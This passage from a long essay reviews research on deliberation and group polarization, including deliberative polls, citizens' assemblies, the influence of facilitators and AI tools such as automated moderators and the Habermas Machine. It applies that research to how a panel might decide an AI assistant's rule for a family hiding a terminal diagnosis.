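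Some of the contrary evidence comes from like-minded groups, which Sunstein would expect to polarize most. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) had people discuss immigration with others who shared their general outlook, but under deliberative rules. *Deliberation in Group Decisions* (Jachimowicz and Puppe, 2025) reports that discussion reduced polarization in these groups. This counts against the idea that putting like-minded people together is enough to make them more extreme.

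Jachimowicz and Puppe ran a preregistered experiment of their own with 216 participants, mostly students, in Karlsruhe, Germany. Each participant had ten points, worth half a euro apiece, and decided how many to keep and how many to give to a local refugee organization. They decided alone, then chatted anonymously in groups of three and voted, then decided alone again. Some groups contained only people who had kept a lot or only people who had kept little, and others were mixed. Half the sessions or so required a unanimous vote, and in the rest the median vote decided. The table shows how many points participants kept or voted to keep, on average:

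| Participants | Alone | In the group | Alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, in like-minded groups | 9.0 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Generous, in like-minded groups | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Selfish, in mixed groups | 8.8 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Generous, in mixed groups | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

When deciding in groups, all four sets of participants moved toward an even split, although the change among generous people in like-minded groups was not statistically significant. Almost all of the movement disappeared when participants decided alone again. *Deliberation and Polarization*, a newer account of the experiment, describes deliberation as a temporary depolarizing mechanism.

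The selfish groups had little room to become more extreme, because they began at 9 out of 10. But that limit doesn't explain why they fell to 7.2. Jachimowicz and Puppe think participants followed a norm of fairness, which was the most common theme in the chats. Even anonymously, few people want to tell others that they plan to keep everything. This resembles the rhetorical asymmetry in the juries, except that here the easier arguments to make favored moderation.

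Jachimowicz and Puppe also conclude that persuasion played no part, since people who had been persuaded would have kept their new position. That conclusion is reasonable for this experiment, but there was little persuasion to observe. The chats averaged about five minutes, and some groups simply accepted the first proposal. Participants didn't know that their groups were like-minded. The researchers also moved the boundary between "selfish" and "generous" from five points to six after seeing the first decisions, which weakens the benefit of preregistration.

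The result may not apply to moral cases that have no obvious compromise. Ten points can be split evenly, which many people regard as fair, but a score of 5 on the grandmother panel's scale leaves the family without an answer.

### What seems to determine the direction

The make-up of the group matters, but the results from Karlsruhe and from Grönlund and colleagues in Finland show that it doesn't decide the outcome alone. Balanced information probably matters too. Sunstein (2000) accepts that James Fishkin's deliberative polls do not systematically polarize, and credits the briefing materials, which present claims of fact and value on each issue. In the laboratory studies, participants had to supply the arguments themselves. If three panelists know six arguments for helping and one against, a briefing with five more against gives them six on each side. Deliberative polls also differ from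 the laboratory studies in other ways, so it is hard to say how much the briefing contributes.

Discussion rules could help in a similar way. A facilitator who asks what the other side would say can bring out arguments that members know but have not mentioned. Sunstein quotes the psychologist Patricia Wallace, who writes that as a group polarizes, members grow reluctant to mention information that might contradict the emerging consensus. Rules can counter this reluctance, but they can't produce arguments that no member knows.

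Requiring a joint verdict has less predictable effects. Sunstein suggests that a unanimity rule may favor the most extreme members, because they tend to be the most confident and the least willing to change position. In Karlsruhe, however, selfish groups voted to keep 6.8 points when they had to be unanimous and 7.6 when they did not. The rule made no significant difference in other groups, perhaps because participants sought agreement anyway. Of the 37 groups that could have decided by the median vote, 29 voted unanimously. Panelists may therefore seek agreement even if the organizer doesn't require a joint verdict.

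If members who dislike a group's direction quit, the rest hear fewer opposing arguments and the group can become even more extreme. Dropout can create a consensus in a Delphi process without anyone changing their mind, but in a continuing discussion it can also change the minds of those who stay.

### Panels from one profession or one country

Suppose an AI developer recruits all twelve panelists from palliative medicine. Physicians in this field often describe withholding information at a family's request as a source of moral conflict, so the panel would probably lean against helping. Its members could name many harms that secrecy does to patients, but they might know fewer of the reasons relatives would give for it. After a thoughtful discussion, the panel's average might fall from 3 to 1.

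A panel of relatives in Jiangsu might move from 7 to 9 on the same case. Both panels would report strong agreement, but they would be further apart than before the discussion, much like the groups in Boulder and Colorado Springs. Polling the members separately would have recorded the same two leanings without exaggerating them. The developer should give less weight to a consensus among people with the same training or background than to the same consensus on a mixed panel.

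Sunstein lists findings on polarization from the United States, Canada, Germany and France, but leaves open whether discussion polarizes people equally across cultures. A developer therefore can't assume that a panel elsewhere would polarize to the same degree or find the same arguments easy to make.

Reminding panelists of what they have in common may make a panel more extreme. In an experiment by Russell Spears and colleagues (1990), psychology students discussed political issues such as nuclear power, either in one office or by computer from separate rooms. The researchers emphasized to some students that they were members of a group and treated others as individuals. Students in separate rooms polarized the most when they thought of themselves as group members and the least when they thought of themselves as individuals, with students in the shared office falling in between. Anonymity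 can protect panelists from the influence of a senior colleague, but an organizer who tells anonymous panelists that they are there "as doctors" may encourage them to answer as they think doctors should. The researchers had also told every student which view people like them tended to support, so the effect may be weaker when panelists have to guess their group's view.

The most direct remedy is to recruit people with other views, ideally more than one per small group. In Asch's line-judging experiments, a single ally who gave the correct answer reduced people's errors by three quarters, even when a large majority gave the wrong one. Dissenters on a moral panel have no comparable visible evidence to point to, but an ally should still make it easier for them to speak up.

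If a developer can recruit from only one profession or country, it can at least collect arguments from outside that group. The palliative physicians could read statements by relatives who concealed a diagnosis and still believe that doing so was right. These statements would add arguments the panel lacks, but the relatives would not be there to defend them when a physician objected.

Someone still has to decide which views to include, and Sunstein concedes that nobody can specify the right mix without making some judgment about the question itself. A panel on the grandmother's case could include someone who thinks families may lie to a patient until she dies, and someone who thinks the assistant should refuse and urge the family to tell her. An organizer who leaves out either view as unreasonable narrows the discussion.

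## What do deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies change?

Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies both choose their members by lot, so organizers don't have to select for each viewpoint. The main difference is that members of a deliberative poll finish by giving their answers privately, while members of an assembly finish by voting on a joint text.

### Private answers or a joint text

| Stage | Deliberative poll | Citizens' assembly |
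|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | A random sample, often several hundred people | Often 100–200 people, drawn by lot |
| Before discussion | Everyone answers a survey | Organizers may take no count of opinions |
| Learning | A written briefing gives arguments for and against each proposal | Experts and advocates speak, usually over several weekends |
| Discussion | Moderated small groups weigh the arguments and write questions for panels of opposing experts | Small groups and full sessions discuss the issue, then draft and revise proposals |
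| Ending | Everyone answers the same survey again, in private | Members vote on a joint text |
| Result | The change in each person's answers | Recommendations, with the votes for and against |

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that ending with private questionnaires frees people from pressure to go along with the crowd. Moderators never call for a show of hands, and nobody asks participants to agree. Any agreement they do reach appears in their questionnaires.

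Ending with a private questionnaire also has drawbacks. A deliberative poll on the grandmother's case might find that support for helping the family had fallen from 58% to 50%, which would still not give the rule-writer a rule. Organizers can also compare answers from before and after only on proposals that were in the first questionnaire. If someone suggests during the weekend that the assistant should help the family ask the grandmother what she wants to know, nobody can tell how many people would have supported that beforehand. An assembly could write the suggestion into its text, but if the text then passed 10–2, some of the ten might have found it merely tolerable.

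### America in One Room

In September 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend called America in One Room. The voters had already rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and 523 of them rated the proposals again before going home. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questionnaire twice without being briefed or joining the discussions.

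The researchers focused on 26 proposals that divided the parties sharply. On each, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans the other, and among people who took a side, most Democrats opposed most Republicans. After the weekend, the parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these changes as significant. The control group's views changed very little.

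The table shows average ratings for four of the proposals:

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let fewer refugees resettle in the US | 3.3, 2.4 | 7.1, 4.7 | 3.8, 2.3 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.8, 3.5 | 2.7, 1.4 | 4.1, 2.2 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2, 8.6 | 4.2, 6.2 | 2.9, 2.4 |
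| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1, 7.9 | 3.5, 3.0 | 4.6, 5.0 |

The parties seldom met in the middle. On refugees, Republicans crossed the midpoint to the Democrats' side, while Democrats moved further from it. Both parties turned against the newborn bonds, but Democrats moved more because they had started out more supportive. A smaller gap between two camps can therefore mean that one side's case was stronger or just easier to make. If an organizer reports only the gap, the rule-writer can't tell which way people moved.

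Fishkin and colleagues think the parties converged because partisans had built their views on one-sided arguments and had rarely taken the other side's seriously. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that divided them less sharply. This fits the explanation, but parties that start closer together also have less room to converge.

People who began at 0 or 10 moved toward the other party's extreme on all 26 proposals. Some of this would happen in any second survey, because people at the end of a scale can only stay put or move inward. But the change was still significant on all 26 when the researchers compared it with the control group's.

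Participants also came to like their opponents more. On a "feeling thermometer", Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose by 14, while the control group's ratings barely changed. This matters to organizers who expect disagreement to remain, because people may find it easier to accept losing to opponents they respect.

Self-selection weakens the comparison with the control group. According to Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022), 2,741 people in the group assigned to deliberate answered the first questionnaire, and the organizers drew the 526 participants from those willing to come. People who give up a weekend to talk politics with strangers may be more open to changing their minds than the controls, many of whom might have declined to come. Fishkin and colleagues also report that some of the effects had faded in later surveys.

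### Separating the discussion from the briefing

A weekend like the one in Dallas combines reading, listening to experts, talking with strangers and having time to think. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes an experiment that separated some of these. In 2002, 133 people from New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns spent a weekend discussing whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. Everyone received a briefing on both issues. The researchers then randomly chose half of the 16 small groups to discuss the airport first and the other half revenue sharing, and surveyed everyone between the two sessions.

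By that point, each issue had one group that had discussed it and another that had only read about it and perhaps chatted informally. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by a network that promotes randomized trials, reports that people who had discussed revenue sharing changed their views on it dramatically, while those who had not yet discussed it did not. Discussion had a smaller effect on views about the airport, probably because people had already heard the arguments. In the previous year, the region's most popular daily had run 74 articles about the airport and mentioned revenue sharing seven times.

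This design would suit an organizer with two hard cases and a large panel. Half the panel would discuss the grandmother's case first and half would discuss the other case first, so each half would serve as the other's control group. Every panelist would take part in a discussion, so nobody would have to come only to fill in a form twice.

In New Haven, the briefing seems to have had little effect on its own. But each session combined small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts and advocates, so participants may have learned more from the panel than from one another.

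Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied an Australian citizens' jury, which is similar to a citizens' assembly but smaller, as it considered an environmental issue. The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer attribute much of the change to "deliberation within", meaning that jurors weighed the considerations in their own heads.

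One jury is weak evidence, and the order of the phases favored information because jurors who had already changed their minds in the first phase had less reason to change them in the second. Still, the two studies are compatible if people learn mostly from witnesses and experts whom they can question. In that case, a panel that can't hold a weekend of discussion might get much of the benefit by letting members hear from a patient whose family deceived her and a relative who kept such a secret, and then giving them time to think.

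### Whether groups follow their majority or their better-off members

In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) checked 21 deliberative polls for three distortions that social pressure might cause. They compared each small group's views on each issue before and after discussion, making 2,601 comparisons.

They define homogenization as a fall in the standard deviation of a group's views. They use "polarization" to mean group polarization. Domination occurs when the group's average moves toward the view its socially advantaged members held at the start. They count men, people with more education and people with higher incomes as advantaged.

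Suppose a small group discussing the grandmother's case starts with an average of 6, with the men averaging 7 and the women 5. If the group ends at 6.5, it has both polarized and shown domination by half a point. The men may have talked over the women, or a woman may have made the best argument for helping. The measure can't distinguish these explanations. Any shift in a single group must go either toward the men's view or away from it, so only a pattern across many groups would be informative.

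Luskin and colleagues found no strong or regular tendency for group members to converge, become more extreme or move toward the views of advantaged members. Groups became very slightly more alike, slightly more moderate and slightly more distant from their advantaged members' views. These results are much more reassuring than those from Boulder and Colorado Springs, where groups of like-minded residents from the two cities moved further apart. Luskin and colleagues found that the effects depend on the design. Deliberative polls mix people at random, give them both sides' arguments and never ask for a group verdict.

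Some groups may have been distorted even though the averages are near zero, because groups that moved toward their richer members' views would cancel out groups that moved the other way. The definition of domination also covers only changes of view, so it would exclude a group where men did most of the talking but persuaded nobody.

### Measuring who changes places

As with the two hypothetical Delphi panels, we can't tell from the narrowing of a group's views whether its members changed order relative to one another. Goyal and colleagues used Kendall's tau, a statistic that compares two rankings of the same people, to measure how much this order changed in real deliberative polls.

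To calculate it, take every possible pair of people. A pair keeps its order if the person who gave the higher rating in the first survey also gave the higher rating in the second. Otherwise the pair has swapped. With n people there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

τ = (pairs that kept their order − pairs that swapped) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau is 1 if nobody has changed places and −1 if the order has completely reversed. Suppose two small panels rate helping the grandmother's family. Each has four members, who start with the same ratings and finish with the same set of ratings:

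| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rating, both panels | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Second rating, first panel | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Second rating, second panel | 8 | 4 | 7 | 5 |

In both panels the variance, the square of the standard deviation, falls by 75%. In the first panel, all six pairs keep their order, so tau is 1. In the second, Ben turns against helping and Carla comes to favor it. Ben swaps places with both Carla and Dev, and the other four pairs keep their order, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

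Tau depends only on the order of the members' views. It would still be 1 if all four members had moved up by one point, or had all moved further from the midpoint without overtaking one another. Tau can therefore also help an organizer interpret a wider spread of views. A high tau suggests that both camps have become more extreme, while a low tau means that different people now hold the extreme views.

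Goyal and colleagues applied tau to two online deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta in 2022 and 2023. In the 2022 poll, 6,342 participants deliberated and answered both surveys, and a control group of 6,101 only answered the surveys. In the 2023 poll, the groups had 1,529 and 1,094 people. The share of swapped pairs in the table is (1 − τ)/2, where τ is the median tau.

| | 2022, deliberated | 2022, surveys only | 2023, deliberated | 2023, surveys only |
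|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median tau | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Pairs that swapped | 38% | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| Questions on which the variance rose | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |

Discussion was associated with more opinion mixing on almost every question. Tau, which falls as opinions mix more, was lower among deliberators than among controls on 97% of the questions in 2022 (69 of 71) and 93% in 2023 (41 of 44). Discussion was less consistently related to disagreement. People who only took the surveys converged on nearly every question, whereas deliberators converged on some and moved apart on others.

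Merely being asked twice might even account for the slight homogenization that Luskin and colleagues found.

The extra mixing was very consistent but small. More than 30% of pairs swapped without any discussion, and deliberation added about three percentage points. Part of the high baseline comes from tied ratings, which Goyal and colleagues broke at random. If two people gave the same rating in one survey and different ratings in the other, they had an even chance of counting as a swap. On a panel of twelve, which has 66 pairs, three percentage points is about two pairs, far too few to distinguish from chance. Organizers of small panels can still look at who crossed sides, but they can't use tau to show that a discussion worked.

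Goyal and colleagues interpret the mixing as a sign that people reconsidered their positions, but it could also be noise. Participants tired by hours of discussion might answer the final questionnaire more carelessly than controls, who had only been waiting for it. Random changes in answers also swap the order of more pairs when the answers are close together. That effect might explain some of the mixing in 2023, when deliberators typically converged more than controls, but not in 2022, when they converged less.

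People with extreme views also moved toward the average, slightly more after deliberation than in the control groups. Here, too, most of the movement occurred without discussion. Even people who answered both surveys at random would seem to moderate, because a random second answer is usually closer to the middle than an extreme first one.

### What people said before others changed their minds

Surveys can't show what led people to reconsider, so Goyal and colleagues analyzed transcripts of a third deliberative poll, run with 38 US colleges and universities in 2021. Its 617 participants met in 116 online groups to discuss eight proposals, such as electing the president by popular vote and giving every adult $1,000 a month. The researchers used language models to score whether each of 6,232 statements supported the proposal, whether it offered something new, and whether it backed up its point.

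In groups that spoke more favorably about a proposal, average opinion moved further toward it, especially where speakers justified their positions better. Speakers' support ran from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favor). At an average level of justification, an extra half-point of support predicted a rise of 0.8 points on the 0–10 opinion scale. Where justification was one point higher on its five-point scale, the same half-point predicted a rise of about 1.0. Novelty made no significant difference.

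Of the four signs of persuasion by reasons in the first section, this comes closest to showing that verdicts depend on the quality of arguments. A headcount alone would not explain why well-justified statements were associated with larger shifts in opinion. But most of the link between support and opinion did not depend on justification, and people may have moved only because they heard that others were in favor.

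The link may also run the other way, from opinions to speech. Someone the briefing has already persuaded will speak in favor of a proposal and then rate it higher, even if the conversation changed nobody's mind. Goyal and colleagues looked separately at participants who had said nothing about a proposal, on average 28% of each group. Their opinions also moved with the support they heard, by 1.2 points for each point of support, and justification again strengthened the link. This makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't exclude it, because silent members read the same briefing and heard the same experts. Nobody assigned some groups to hear better arguments than others, so the evidence is observational.

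The study also measures "justification" narrowly, by having a model score whether a statement included examples or anecdotes. A panelist who described how her aunt had felt betrayed by a family secret would score well. One who argued that a family's good intentions don't give it authority over what a relative may know would probably score worse, although that is also a reason. The finding about novelty is uncertain too because, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge, the measure may be flawed.

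Earlier studies they cite reported broadly similar findings. Gerber and colleagues (2014) examined 13 small groups in EuroPolis, a deliberative poll of European citizens, and found that statements backed by reasons produced more opinion change. Nakazawa and colleagues (2024) found that sharing personal experiences had a significant effect among 65 people in eight groups. Reasons and personal stories might both help a panel on the grandmother's case, but a moving story can persuade people whether or not it is typical. An organizer who invites stories should also tell the panel how common such experiences are.

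### Two assemblies on moral questions

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly took up abortion in 2016. Its 99 members, drawn from the public, spent five weekends on a clause in the constitution that gave a fetus and its mother an equal right to life. In secret ballots in April 2017, they voted 79–12 against keeping the clause unchanged. They split more evenly, 50–39, between amending or replacing it and deleting it. 64% favored making abortion lawful for any reason, though members disagreed about how late in pregnancy it should be allowed. In a 2018 referendum, about 66% of voters chose to repeal the clause.

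France convened 184 citizens in December 2022 to consider whether to legalize assisted dying. After nine weekends, about three quarters of those voting favored allowing some form of it. In April 2023, 92% approved the final report, which also set out the minority's position.

Both assemblies agreed more readily on some things than on others. Irish members were nearly unanimous that the existing clause was wrong but divided over what should replace it. French members who opposed assisted dying could vote for the report because it stated their view fairly. On the grandmother's case, a panel might likewise vote 11–1 for a report that describes both sides accurately and still split 7–5 on whether the assistant should help. If a newspaper said only that the panel had adopted its report almost unanimously, readers would misunderstand what the panel had agreed on.

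These ballots don't show how many members changed their minds, since a 79–12 vote after five weekends might have been 79–12 on the first morning. A secret ballot protected Irish members from the pressure of a show of hands, but they were still choosing among options the assembly had framed together, after months of meeting.

### Agreeing on the options without agreeing on the answer

Dryzek and Niemeyer also describe a meta-consensus about options, in which people agree on which options are available and how they relate to one another but rank them differently. On this account, discussion should produce more agreement about what is at stake than about the answer.

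Farrar and colleagues tested part of this claim with a property called single-peakedness. A group's rankings are single-peaked if the options can stand in a line so that each person has a favorite and likes the others less the further they are from it, in either direction. The panel on the grandmother's case might consider three options. The assistant could help the family keep the secret, help the family ask the grandmother how much she wants to know, or refuse. Asking seems to belong in the middle. Suppose the panelists rank the options as follows:

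| Panelists | Ranking before discussion | Ranking after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Help, refuse, ask | Help, ask, refuse |
| 4 | Ask, help, refuse | Ask, help, refuse |
| 5 | Refuse, ask, help | Refuse, ask, help |

Before the discussion, the panel prefers helping to refusing by 7–5, refusing to asking by 8–4, and asking to helping by 9–3. Every option loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. Condorcet also described this kind of cycle. Three panelists cause it by putting asking last, perhaps because they think any question would give the secret away.

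During the discussion, someone points out that a doctor can ask a patient how much she wants to hear without revealing anything. The three now see asking as closer to what they want than a flat refusal. Asking then wins every comparison, beating refusing by 7–5 and helping by 9–3. Nobody has changed their first choice, so a poll that recorded only first choices would show no effect and would still put refusal ahead with five votes.

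Farrar and colleagues measure how close a group is to single-peakedness by dividing the size of its largest single-peaked subset by the size of the group. By this measure, the panel goes from 9/12, or 0.75, to 1. J-PAL reports that deliberation in New Haven brought rankings closer to single-peakedness, particularly on the less familiar issue of revenue sharing.

That supports Dryzek and Niemeyer, although a shared view of the options need not come from good reasoning. Farrar and colleagues note that people might work out a natural order for themselves, influence one another, or adopt the order that political elites already use. If the briefing presents asking the grandmother as the moderate choice, panelists may accept that description. The resulting majority would be stable, but whoever wrote the briefing would have helped create it.

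### Discussion against a majority vote in Nairobi

None of these studies can show whether discussion led people to a better answer. Grillos's *Participation improves collective decisions (when it involves deliberation)* tested this with 570 people in Nairobi, using a decision that did have a best answer. Teams of five would earn money for a shared fund by performing one of three computer tasks: counting letters, moving sliders to a target number, or responding to colored arrows. Everyone had already practiced all three, so Grillos knew which one each team was best at.

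Some teams chose their task by majority vote without discussing it. In others, each member stated a preference and gave a reason, and the team talked until everyone agreed. Control teams got a task at random.

| | Random task | Majority vote | Discussion until agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that got their most profitable task | about 30% | under 40% | over 65% |
| Members who got their first choice | about a third | 51% | 48% |
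| Members who later switched to preferring the team's task | under 20% | under 20% | 31% |

Teams that talked earned 9% more than teams that voted. They did so by choosing better tasks, since Grillos found no clear evidence that they worked harder. *Deliberation improves collective decisions* (Grillos, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports separate results for teams in which most members had initially preferred a less profitable task. Nine of the 15 such teams that talked still chose the most profitable one, compared with four of the 18 that voted. Conformity to the initial majority would not explain why the talking teams overturned it so often.

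Discussion also made people more satisfied with the result, even though slightly fewer of them got their first choice. In teams that talked, 85% completely agreed with the decision, compared with fewer than 60% in teams that voted. About 69% of people in teams that talked thought the process was completely fair, compared with about 59% in teams that voted.

The experiment compared discussion, reason-giving and a consensus rule together with a vote that involved none of them, so we can't tell which part helped. The conditions also favored discussion, because each member knew how well they had done in practice, which the others didn't know, and everyone wanted the same thing. A moral panel is in that position when members hold different facts, such as how families in their own community usually handle a terminal diagnosis, but not when they know the same facts and disagree about whether deceiving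 the grandmother would wrong her.

Even where people share a goal, voting can do nearly as well as deliberation. ICLD's *Designing Local Democracy for Health*, from a Swedish center for local democracy, reports a randomized trial in which Kenyan villages chose a health project by different procedures. Infant mortality fell by 29% in villages that deliberated and 27% in those that voted. Residents may already have known which project their village needed. If so, they had less to learn from talking than the teams in Nairobi, whose members had met only that day.

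## How much do facilitators and organizers shape the result?

Before any team in Nairobi started talking, Grillos had chosen the three tasks the teams could pick from. On a moral panel, people without a vote also make choices that can change the verdict. The table shows how this might happen in the grandmother's case.

| Choice | How it could favor one side | Does it affect an independent poll? |
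|---|---|---|
| Which cases to use | If the other families in the set lie for money, secrecy looks worse | Yes |
| Wording | "Help spare her" invites a different answer from "help deceive her" | Yes |
| Options on offer | A yes-or-no question leaves out asking her what she wants to know | Yes |
| Briefing materials | The briefing quotes three patients who felt betrayed and one who was grateful | Only if panelists get a briefing |
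| Experts | A physician speaks with more authority than a relative | Only if panelists hear from experts |
| Speaking order | The first speaker decides which question the rest are answering | No |
| Facilitator's remarks | The facilitator nods at one side's arguments | No |
| Summaries and drafts | The draft turns five opponents into "some concerns" | Only when the organizer reports the result |

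Most of the experimental evidence concerns facilitators, whom organizers can easily assign to groups at random.

### Discussion leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe

São Tomé and Príncipe, a small island state off central Africa, held a national consultation on its economic priorities, including how to use expected oil revenue. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) used the consultation as a field experiment in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*. The discussion leaders were local officials and civil society figures. The organizers assigned them to groups at random, and some led more than one group.

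Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, report that differences between leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in groups' answers, so groups with the same leader tended to agree more than groups with different leaders. Opinions also moved toward the leaders' own preferences.

The researchers recorded the leaders' preferences a week after the meetings, so some leaders may have picked up their views from their groups. That could inflate the match between leaders' preferences and groups' answers, but it would not explain why several groups under one leader resembled one another. It is unclear whether the leaders influenced their groups by arguing well or by commanding deference, because either would produce the same results.

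### Three scripted remarks

Spada and Vreeland studied what happens when a moderator openly takes a side. In 2007, 107 Yale students in a politics course discussed their own coursework in 24 small groups. They spent 15 minutes on whether to write three short papers or one short and one long, and another 15 on the form of the exam. They then voted by secret ballot. The result was binding, and the students did not know they were in an experiment.

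The moderators were graduate students with no power over anyone's grades. Each was randomly assigned to be neutral or to favor one of the options. Those who took a side read out three short arguments for it, at the beginning, middle and end, and nodded or shook their heads as students spoke. Several complained that the script left them feeling paralyzed.

Moderators who took a side changed how students voted. With a neutral moderator, 17% of students voted for the long paper, compared with about 38% when the moderator argued for it and about 3% when the moderator argued against it. In the exam discussion, 94% chose the popular option under a neutral moderator and about 74% when the moderator opposed it. Arguing for the already popular option had a statistically weak effect because few students were left to convert.

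These estimates are less certain than the Spada and Vreeland significance tests suggest. The tests treat the 107 students as independent observations, although everyone in a group heard the same script and the same classmates. If votes within a group had a correlation of 0.3, the effective-number formula would give about 52 independent observations instead of 107.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the moderators' authority from that of their arguments, since they gave both an endorsement and reasons. One practical reason was that students who chose the long paper could use the short one as a draft of it, and some students may simply have found that convincing. The setup is still a problem for anyone writing a panel's rules, because only one side had an extra advocate, who also opened and closed the discussion.

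Speaking rules also affected the result in at least one vote. Some groups, again chosen at random, had to let everyone speak before anyone spoke twice. This raised support for the unpopular long paper by 17 percentage points but had no significant effect on the exam vote. A rule that treats everyone alike can help one side if that side's supporters would otherwise have kept quiet.

Facilitators elsewhere have been far less restrained. Spada attended weekly budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where moderators interrupted, shouted, and warned participants that anyone who criticized the city government would get no money for their projects.

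### Facilitators who kept their views to themselves

A nationwide experiment in Tanzania gave a more reassuring result. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, surveyed 2,000 adults about how to use the country's newly discovered natural gas, and invited some of them to a two-day deliberative poll in groups of about 15. The researchers matched participants and facilitators at random, and told facilitators never to give their own opinions, only to encourage people to speak.

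Participants did not move toward their facilitator's initial views. The researchers also asked facilitators to describe their group's mood afterward and compared these reports with participants' private answers. The facilitators did not tend to slant their reports toward their own preferences, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who relies on a facilitator's summary.

Fishkin, who invented deliberative polling, co-wrote the paper, but the random assignment makes the finding credible. It conflicts less with the São Tomé result than it might seem to, because the Tanzanian facilitators were told to stay passive and nobody asked their groups for a joint answer. A facilitator who has to bring a group to a conclusion has more opportunities to influence it.

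Random assignment of facilitators can't reveal a bias that all groups share. In Tanzania, every group watched the same film and put its questions to the same kind of expert panel. A committee of experts and political leaders had helped choose the six policy questions. After deliberating, participants turned sharply against paying out gas revenue to households in cash, which Tanzania's policy elites also opposed. Participants may have heard good arguments against it, or the materials and experts may have favored the elites' view.

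Two findings count against the second explanation. People who only watched the film did not measurably change their opinions. Participants were already more opposed to fuel subsidies than the elites were, yet deliberation strengthened their opposition, so they were not just adopting elite views. Neither finding rules out the influence of the experts, whom only the deliberating groups could question.

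### An automated moderator

A facilitator with no opinions would remove one source of bias. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which hosted the polls with Meta, replaces the human moderator of a video discussion with software. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, the platform's designers wanted to reproduce a moderator's work of calling on speakers, drawing out quiet people, keeping time and keeping to the agenda. More than 30,000 people had used the platform by the end of 2025 (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026, *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*).

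Participants who want to speak join a queue that everyone can see, and each turn lasts up to 45 seconds. A group can vote to move to the next agenda item. At the end, members draft, edit and rank questions for a panel of experts.

The software also sends private prompts to people who have said little. A human moderator has to call on them in front of everyone, which may embarrass them. The prompts can also suggest an argument the group has barely discussed. This could help a lopsided panel, whose members tend to repeat the arguments they share. If the grandmother panel spends half an hour on honesty, a quiet member might get a prompt about the relatives who will have to live with the grandmother's distress.

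Gelauff and colleagues report on two randomized comparisons. In Finland, Grönlund and colleagues (2024) assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted similarly in all three groups. Reul and colleagues (2026) found mostly the same result in Nepal, where technical problems were greater and participants used audio only.

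Spada and Vreeland suggested that deliberative polls might avoid group polarization because professional moderators, trained in resolving conflict, steer people toward agreement. If so, the Finnish groups without a human moderator should have moved differently from those with one. Their average shifts were similar, which doesn't rule out small effects but makes it unlikely that human moderators produce most of the shifts seen in deliberative polls.

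The automated moderator avoids some of the ways a human facilitator can sway a discussion, such as favoring a friend, losing patience or nodding at arguments they like. Its speaking queue does less to even out participation than one might expect. In the 2021 poll of college students that Goyal and colleagues analyzed, more than a quarter of a typical group said nothing about a given proposal. The organizer also still controls the agenda, briefing, choice of experts and survey questions.

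Automated moderation also introduces choices of its own. A 45-second limit favors the side whose argument takes less time to make, which in the grandmother's case is probably refusal. Prompts about neglected arguments require a person or model to decide what counts as an argument. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) object to AI moderators that enforce speaking times regardless of emotion or context. They prefer software that privately coaches inexperienced human facilitators, so that people become better at running discussions themselves. That may be better for civic life, but it lets the facilitator's opinions influence the discussion again.

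### The Habermas Machine

Whoever drafts a panel's joint statement has more influence than someone who only manages the speaking turns. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system to do the drafting and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that legitimate agreement comes from free argument among equals. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works in five steps:

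1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes several candidate statements of the group's view.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and the system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election.
4. Members read and rank the leading statements, and each writes a critique of the winner.
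5. The language model uses the critiques to write revised statements. The system selects among them in the same way, and members give their final verdict.

In several experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. In direct comparisons, they chose the system's statement 56% of the time. The margin was modest, and the mediators were other participants, not professional facilitators. Members' positions moved closer together afterward. An online citizens' assembly with a representative British sample produced similar results.

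An analysis of the texts suggested that successful statements included dissenters' points while respecting the majority's position. The critiques probably help, because members whose views the first draft left out can object before the text is final. The simulated election protects dissenters less, because its rule picks any statement that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. If seven of the grandmother's twelve panelists have the same ranking, their favorite wins, however much the other five dislike it.

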